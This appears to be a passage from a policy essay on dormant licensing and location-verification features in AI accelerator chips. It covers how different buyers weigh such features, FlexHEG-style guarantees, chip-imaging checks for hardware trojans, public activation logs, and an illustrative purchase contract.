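Supporters reply that the industry's demand is impossible to meet, because trade associations want companies to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, yet oppose the law that would bring about that deployment. The Action Fund also points out that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location would be a small change. It notes that the bill allows on-site audits for data centers that stay offline.

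They also offer buyers wider access to chips. Some lawmakers resist larger exports because they fear that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies will divert the chips. This objection would weaken if buyers could prove where their chips were. Dorsey (2026) argues in a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, that location verification should be standard practice. CNAS had earlier recommended that the Commerce Department exempt chips with governance features from new export restrictions. An exemption would help buyers worried about their next delivery only if later administrations kept it.

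Some owners want tracking for their own protection, and those who fear theft have a reason to pay for it. Reuters reported that Google already tracks its in-house AI chips, and others in its data centers, for security. GeoComply signed an industry letter supporting the bill and called better verification a straightforward win, though it sells location checks and would gain business from the law.

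These benefits come mostly from features that are already working. A dormant location check cannot help an owner find a stolen chip or show an export official where a chip is. A seller offering a dormant feature would have to rely on the government promising easier exports, which it has less reason to do while the feature is switched off.

### How the choice differs among buyers

The table shows how four kinds of buyer would probably approach an American chip with a dormant license check. Most entries are inferences from each buyer's position, because little direct evidence exists apart from the Chinese reactions to the H20 and H200.

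| Buyer | Main worry | Alternatives | Ways to influence the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud companies | Outages and broken contracts with customers | Chips they design themselves | Large orders, US courts, Congress |
| Allied governments | A US order during a political dispute | Few at the same performance | Diplomacy, perhaps a key of their own |
| Gulf states | Losing the use of very large investments | Limited supplies of Chinese chips | Money, but they need US export licenses |
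| Chinese companies | Shutdown in a conflict, and their own government's disapproval | Chinese chips, older stock, smuggled chips | Almost none in Washington |

A large cloud company would probably object more to losing control than to being monitored. Google and Amazon also design accelerators for their own data centers, so if a rule covered only chips for sale, they could avoid it by using more of their own. NVIDIA would then sell them fewer chips, and the activation authority would cover fewer accelerators.

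An allied government has less reason to fear a deliberate attack, but alliances can change during a chip's life. In March 2025, some European politicians worried that the United States could disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to their countries. The Pentagon denied that the jet had a kill switch, but this did not end the concern, because the jets still depended on American software updates and spare parts. A dormant feature would worry buyers more, because the seller would be confirming that the switch existed.

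Gulf states want large numbers of advanced chips and cannot yet make their own. The US government can make a dormant feature a condition of export licenses for these chips, so these states might accept it and bargain over its limits. They would have more leverage if another country could supply similar chips in quantity.

No supplier outside the United States can currently replace NVIDIA's chips at scale. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, said that NVIDIA's leading chips were five to eight times more powerful than the best from Huawei, China's main supplier, so replacing 10,000 of them would take 50,000 to 80,000 Huawei chips, along with the space and power to run them. Feith also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. With US production at 6.89 million chips of NVIDIA's B300 class,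 Huawei's output would equal about 69,000 to 138,000 such chips, all of which Chinese customers alone could use.

Rivals would gain more from distrust over several years, because buyers who refuse American chips give a weaker manufacturer guaranteed revenue to improve its chips. Buyers outside China would then have a real choice, though those who chose Huawei would worry about Beijing instead of Washington.

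AMD is a closer competitor, so a distrustful buyer could turn to it if NVIDIA added a dormant feature voluntarily. If US law required the feature from every American manufacturer, AMD's chips would have it too, and NVIDIA would lose fewer sales. A company that might tolerate a legal requirement therefore still has good reason not to add the feature voluntarily.

### Whether dormancy reassures buyers

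Dormant features have some appeal for buyers. While the feature is dormant, the chip sends no data and needs no license server, and the buyer may expect to replace the chip before any government acts. A military laboratory that could never allow an active location check might accept a dormant one. If the feature can stop the chip, an outage at the authority can't halt the buyer's work while the feature is dormant.

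An active feature with a narrow purpose gives the buyer something to observe. Suppose a location check ran on 100,000 chips for a year and never wrongly interrupted one. If the true rate of such faults were 3 per 100,000 chips a year, the chance of a year without any would be

(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 0.05

The buyer could therefore be about 95% confident that the rate was lower than that. A dormant feature produces no such record unless someone tests it. The record is evidence only about accidents, because an authority that behaved well for three years could still misuse the feature in a crisis.

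An active feature with a narrow function does not reassure every buyer either. In December 2025, just after Trump approved the H200 for sale to China, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, which it calls read-only. The newsletter article *Beijing’s Nvidia Refusal* argued that the timing risked reinforcing Chinese fears. A government that already expects hostility may see a working location check as proof that the seller could build something worse.

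For most other buyers, dormancy probably increases distrust if the dormant feature has broader powers than the active one. A buyer can read the software for an active location check, watch its traffic and see that it doesn't stop the chip. With a dormant license check, the buyer has to judge a government that may not be in office yet and rules that nobody has written. The low chance of activation helps only buyers who could cope if the feature were activated.

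The comparison between dormant and active features is closer if both have the same narrow powers. A dormant location check that could never slow the chip would expose the owner to less risk than an equally limited active one until activation, and to no more afterward. The seller would still have to convince the buyer that the circuits could not slow the chip, and an active feature's good record would not prove that either.

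## Limiting and proving what a dormant feature can do

A buyer considering a chip with a dormant feature needs to know the most the feature could do, whether it is inactive now, and whether anyone could activate it without the buyer noticing. A written promise is weak evidence of any of this. Outside inspections, public records and the absence of circuits the feature would need to do more are stronger evidence.

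### What is the most the feature could do?

The firmest way to limit a dormant feature is to leave out the circuits it would need to do more than intended. If a dormant meter connects only to the part of the chip that signs reports, activating it could expose what the owner computes, but no firmware update could make it slow or stop the chip. Petrie and colleagues argue that devices used only for verification would give states no coercive power they lack today. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that owners would know what they were reporting and could refuse, for example if a demand was illegal.

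A FlexHEG device offers less assurance that it will never be used to block a workload, even if its firmware only verifies claims. Its interlock sits in the path of the chip's data, so new firmware could use the same hardware for blocking. To rule that out, the manufacturer would have to build a version that can read and sign the data but cannot block it.

Buyers also want a limit on what the feature can reveal. Dalrymple's criteria for FlexHEG require that no later firmware can turn the device into a covert surveillance tool, and that the device can work without an outgoing connection. A location check could meet both conditions if satellites broadcast signed signals and the data center received them through an antenna and a one-way link. The chip could then apply a location rule without reporting its location.

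A regulator that relies on verification alone can't stop an owner who refuses to report. This may matter less between rival states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that agreements based on verification are likely to be more stable than agreements enforced by the chips, because a state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once. If the chips enforced the rules, that state would first have to remove the restrictions on its own chips.

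The seller can guarantee that some uses will remain available even if a feature can restrict the chip. FlexHEG's version of this guarantee is a baseline ruleset, a short list of permissions that apply when a device's license or current rules expire. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. In a chip with a dormant feature, the baseline would be the minimum set of permissions the owner keeps after activation, whatever the activation authority decides.

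| Permanent guarantee | What the owner can always do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum performance | Run anything at a fraction of full speed | Enough slow chips can still complete a large training run |
| Small clusters | Run anything at full speed on a limited number of chips | An owner might combine many small clusters |
| Approved workloads | Run specific programs that the authorities have signed | A program may turn out to be dangerous after approval |

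Petrie and Aarne warn that a guaranteed minimum performance could be set too high to govern anything or too low to be worth having, and a single guarantee may be both. At full speed, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. At a guaranteed 10% of full speed they would need 289 days, so an owner could still complete a forbidden training run in less than a year. A guarantee of 1% would stretch the run to about eight years, but at that speed a company serving customers would need 100 times as many chips to do the same work.

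A cluster limit suits both sides better. Sixty-four chips at full speed would take about 124 years to reach 10^26 operations, but they could still do a lot of ordinary work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests setting the limit near the amount of computing malicious actors could get anyway, for example from consumer chips.

The clusters are hard to keep separate. An owner could divide 100,000 chips into about 1,560 clusters of 64 and have them exchange results. FlexHEG's guarantee processors could encrypt each chip's output and give the key only to chips on an agreed list, but a cluster is useless if no data can leave it. The baseline therefore has to limit outgoing bandwidth too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train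 large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. If they can, a bandwidth limit that looked safe when the chip was sold could be too loose a few years later.

Approved workloads could include running a particular model with its safeguards in place or running a common scientific simulation. If the authorities signed the most popular models, most chips that run finished models could operate without a license, and only developers would need to apply for one. A cloud company serving these models might hardly notice activation. However, one state could undermine an agreement by approving its own programs, and nobody could withdraw an approval if a model turned out to be dangerous.

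The authority cannot correct any of these guarantees without the owner's help, and an owner who has found a loophole has no reason to help. The chip could accept changes to the baseline that both the authority and the owner sign, but this would close the loophole only for owners who were not exploiting it.

Rules that limit future rules are even harder to implement. Petrie and colleagues point out that engineers would have to define terms such as "kill switch" and "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to recognize them, then put the definitions in firmware that nobody can update. They consider this probably infeasible in early versions.

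Leaving a circuit out of the chip limits what a dormant feature can do without anyone having to define what it is allowed to do. For example, if the feature can only turn off the fast links between chips, every chip keeps running after it is activated. An H100's maximum bandwidth to other chips would fall by about 86%, from 900 gigabytes per second to the 128 available through its slower connection to the rest of the server. That would slow a large training run but might not prevent it, and a regulator could never make the restriction stronger.

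### Is it inactive now?

The simplest evidence is a signed report of the chip's fuses and firmware, which could also include the serial number of the last order the chip accepted. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA already supports checking attestations against a local table of public keys, so a data center could verify these reports without an internet connection. The reports would help a buyer who trusts the manufacturer but fears that someone activated the feature during shipping.

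A buyer who distrusts the manufacturer needs more evidence than a signed report. The signature proves that the report came from a chip with a particular key, but the manufacturer vouched for that key, designed the circuit that reads the fuse and wrote the firmware that fills in the report. It could make a chip that reports the feature as inactive even when it is active. More reports would not help, because they would all depend on the same company.

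Even an accurate report covers only the feature that the seller has declared. Harack and colleagues explain that inspectors can check a declared object much more easily than they can prove that no undeclared one exists. A report can show that a fuse is unwritten, but not that the chip has no other way to activate the feature.

An open design lets the buyer's experts look for other ways to use the dormant feature. FlexHEG's designers want the whole mechanism to be open source and name OpenTitan and Caliptra, both open root-of-trust designs, as possible starting points. Dalrymple says a US military research program showed between 2013 and 2017 that engineers can produce software with no exploitable bugs. He is less sure that anyone can secure hardware against physical attacks.

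Reviewers can still miss a deliberate weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions speculation that the National Security Agency subtly weakened two US encryption standards. It recommends that designers justify every choice to experts from rival states. If that fails, each of two rival blocs could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if their outputs disagreed. A buyer of a dormant feature would instead want the chip to run normally unless both processors confirm the activation order, which would let either bloc prevent activation.

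If the guarantee processor is open to inspection but the rest of the accelerator is secret, most of the chip goes unexamined. Chip designers and manufacturers guard their trade secrets, and Harack and colleagues expect them and their governments to resist joint inspection. An independent auditor, whom the buyer helps choose, could more realistically examine the full design under a confidentiality agreement. The buyer would then also depend on the auditor's skill and honesty.

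The buyer must also know that the finished chip matches the design. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 test of one way to check this. Researchers ground and etched away parts of four chips, photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each standard cell, a small ready-made logic circuit, with the design files. They could not alter finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the files. The software found 37 of them and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. The three changes it missed were all on the 28-nanometer chip, which had the smallest features.

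The researchers hoped better images would solve the problem. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reexamined the same images and found that some of the difficulty lies in the cells themselves. Their improved method detected all of the original changes. But on all four chips they also found pairs of cells that work differently yet look identical, or nearly identical, from the back. In many pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. The problem was much worse on the chip with the smallest features, and current accelerators have far smaller features than that chip.

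In one such pair, one cell holds a wire at 0 and the other holds it at 1. Suppose a dormant feature's published design includes a factory test that activates the feature, and a wire fixed at 0 keeps that test off. Swapping one cell could turn the test on in the finished chip with no visible difference from the layout. To demonstrate the danger, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor that gives an attacker greater privileges on a small open-source processor. They recommend that designers of security-critical chips avoid look-alike cells, and they expect this to have little effect on area or speed. A buyer could ask for this in the contract and check the design files for such cells.

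Their study assumes that the original design is trustworthy and that someone alters it on the way to the factory or at the factory. Comparing chips with the layout would also catch a manufacturer that published one design and made another, if the difference was visible. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor in the published design, so the buyer needs the audit as well.

Imaging also destroys the chip. Harack and colleagues know of no other way to examine tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. The buyer must therefore infer the state of the chips it keeps from those it destroys. This works better against a hidden switch meant to stop a data center than against spying, because the switch must be in a large share of the chips. If it were in half of them, there would be about a 97% chance of finding at least one in a random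 sample of five. A spy might need only one altered chip, which no affordable sample is likely to contain.

Simpler chips are easier to check. The hardware designer bunnie (2026) introduced the Baochip-1x, a small processor with a mostly open design, in *Our Campaign Has Launched!*. Its packaging lets owners examine the silicon with infrared light without damaging it, according to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*. The images are too coarse to show every transistor, but bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* explains that they can reveal extra blocks of memory that could conceal malicious code. A manufacturer could put the dormant feature's controller in a separate chip of this kind. The buyer could then inspect each controller, but not the accelerator beside it.

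Isolating a data center from outside connections gives the buyer some protection without any inspection. A hidden remote command cannot easily reach the chips, though a hidden timer would still work.

### Will the buyer know if that changes?

An inspection on the day of delivery says nothing about the following year. The key holders cannot easily prove that they have signed no secret activation order, but the buyer does not need that proof if the chip rejects orders that nobody has published. A public log could work as follows:

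1. The key holders sign an order and send it to three independent log operators.
2. Each operator publishes the order and signs a dated receipt.
3. If the key holders have not withdrawn the order after 90 days, each operator signs another receipt.
4. The chip accepts the order only if it comes with both receipts from at least two operators, dated at least 90 days apart.

The chip compares signed dates, so it does not need a clock. It would reject a secret order because the order would have no receipts. One dishonest operator could not fake the notice period or block an order. Two could backdate their receipts, so the buyer would want the operators to be in different countries. A flaw in the chip's check would also make the log ineffective.

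This arrangement fits Dalrymple's requirement that a chip restrict its owner only under openly disclosed policies, with no secret way for an authority to shut the owner down. He allows a policy to contain some confidential data, such as the questions in a safety test. The published log could then include only a description and a hash of that data, and the buyer would have to trust the description.

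The 90-day notice would be far too slow for the 10-minute emergency updates that Dalrymple also wants. The chip could accept a short-term limit as soon as the operators publish it and require full notice for anything longer. Like a long license interval, a notice period also gives the targeted owners time to finish a training run or disable the feature before the order takes effect.

A local indicator would warn the buyer if someone bypassed the log. The manufacturer could connect an electrical contact directly to the activation latch, and the data center's own equipment could monitor it. Because the signal would not pass through the chip's firmware, compromised firmware could not hide the change. The manufacturer could still have wired the contact to give a false signal. The buyer can test for this by having the authority activate a few sample chips and checking whether the signal changes.

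An expiry date limits how long the buyer has to keep watching. The log operators could publish a signed date every day. Once the agreed date had passed, the owner could load that day's signed date into the chip, and the chip would write a fuse that permanently disables activation. Unlike an activation order, this message benefits the owner, who therefore has a reason to deliver it. This method fails if the operators close down before the agreed date, so the contract should name replacements whose keys are already in the chip.

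### An example sale

Suppose a company in an allied country buys 10,000 accelerators in 2028 for $500 million. It mostly runs finished models for local businesses and trains a few of its own. The chips sit in servers of eight, with separate ports for fast links to other servers. The dormant feature is a gate on those ports. Five of seven governments acting together could activate it to break up large training clusters. The contract has six main terms.

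| Written term | Technical guarantee | Risk that remains for the buyer | What a future regulator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature can close only the fast links between servers, so each server always works at full speed | The published design has no other gate | A hidden gate elsewhere, or slower service for models that need more than eight chips | Any way to stop a single server, or to block slower routes between servers |
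| The feature is inactive at delivery | Every chip signs a report, and the buyer sends 20 random chips for destructive comparison with the design | False reports, and changes that imaging cannot show | Secrecy about the design, which attackers can now study too |
| No activation without 90 days' public notice | The chip requires two dated receipts from at least two log operators | Dishonest operators, or a flaw in the check | Fast action in an emergency |
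| The buyer can detect activation immediately | A contact on the latch sends a signal to the buyer's equipment | False wiring in chips that nobody tested | Covert activation |
| No activation after December 31, 2032 | A signed date lets the chip write a fuse that disables the feature | The operators stop signing dates | Control over older chips |
| The chip needs no license while the feature is dormant | The published design has no timer that can stop the chip | A hidden timer | Any way to compel an owner who ignores the order |

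The 20 sample chips cost $1 million, or 0.2% of the purchase, plus the laboratory's fee. If someone had altered a fifth of the chips in a visible way, the sample would have about a 99% chance of including at least one altered chip.

Suppose five governments sign an activation order in 2030. The buyer reads it in the log the same day and has 90 days to finish its training, object through its own government or move work elsewhere. If it installs the order, the indicators change and large training runs slow down, but models that fit on one server run as before. If it refuses, its chips keep working normally, but the seller can withhold the next delivery, which may be enough to persuade a company that plans to expand.

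Some of these promises restrict a regulator more than others. A promise that the feature will expire after four years restricts it little, because an accelerator is useful for the most advanced AI work for about that long. A promise not to use a timer restricts it much more, because the order then depends on the owner's cooperation. A promise that each server can always run at full speed seems to restrict it little in 2028, when eight chips would need almost 1,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. That promise could become a serious restriction if developers found a way to build dangerous models with far less computing.

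The earlier cost example gives a rough idea of how much a seller can promise. In that example, the feature cost $950 million, including $500 million in lost sales, and had an expected benefit of $875 million, so it was not worth including. Suppose these promises won back all the lost sales, reducing the cost to $450 million. The feature would then be worth including if the promises cut the expected benefit by a fifth, to $700 million, but not if they halved it, to about $438 million.

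How much the benefit falls depends on why a government wants the feature. A government preparing for a treaty that will take years to negotiate can easily accept 90 days' notice, but one that wants to stop a dangerous training run within hours could not. Buyers would then have to accept a chip that someone can restrict at short notice.
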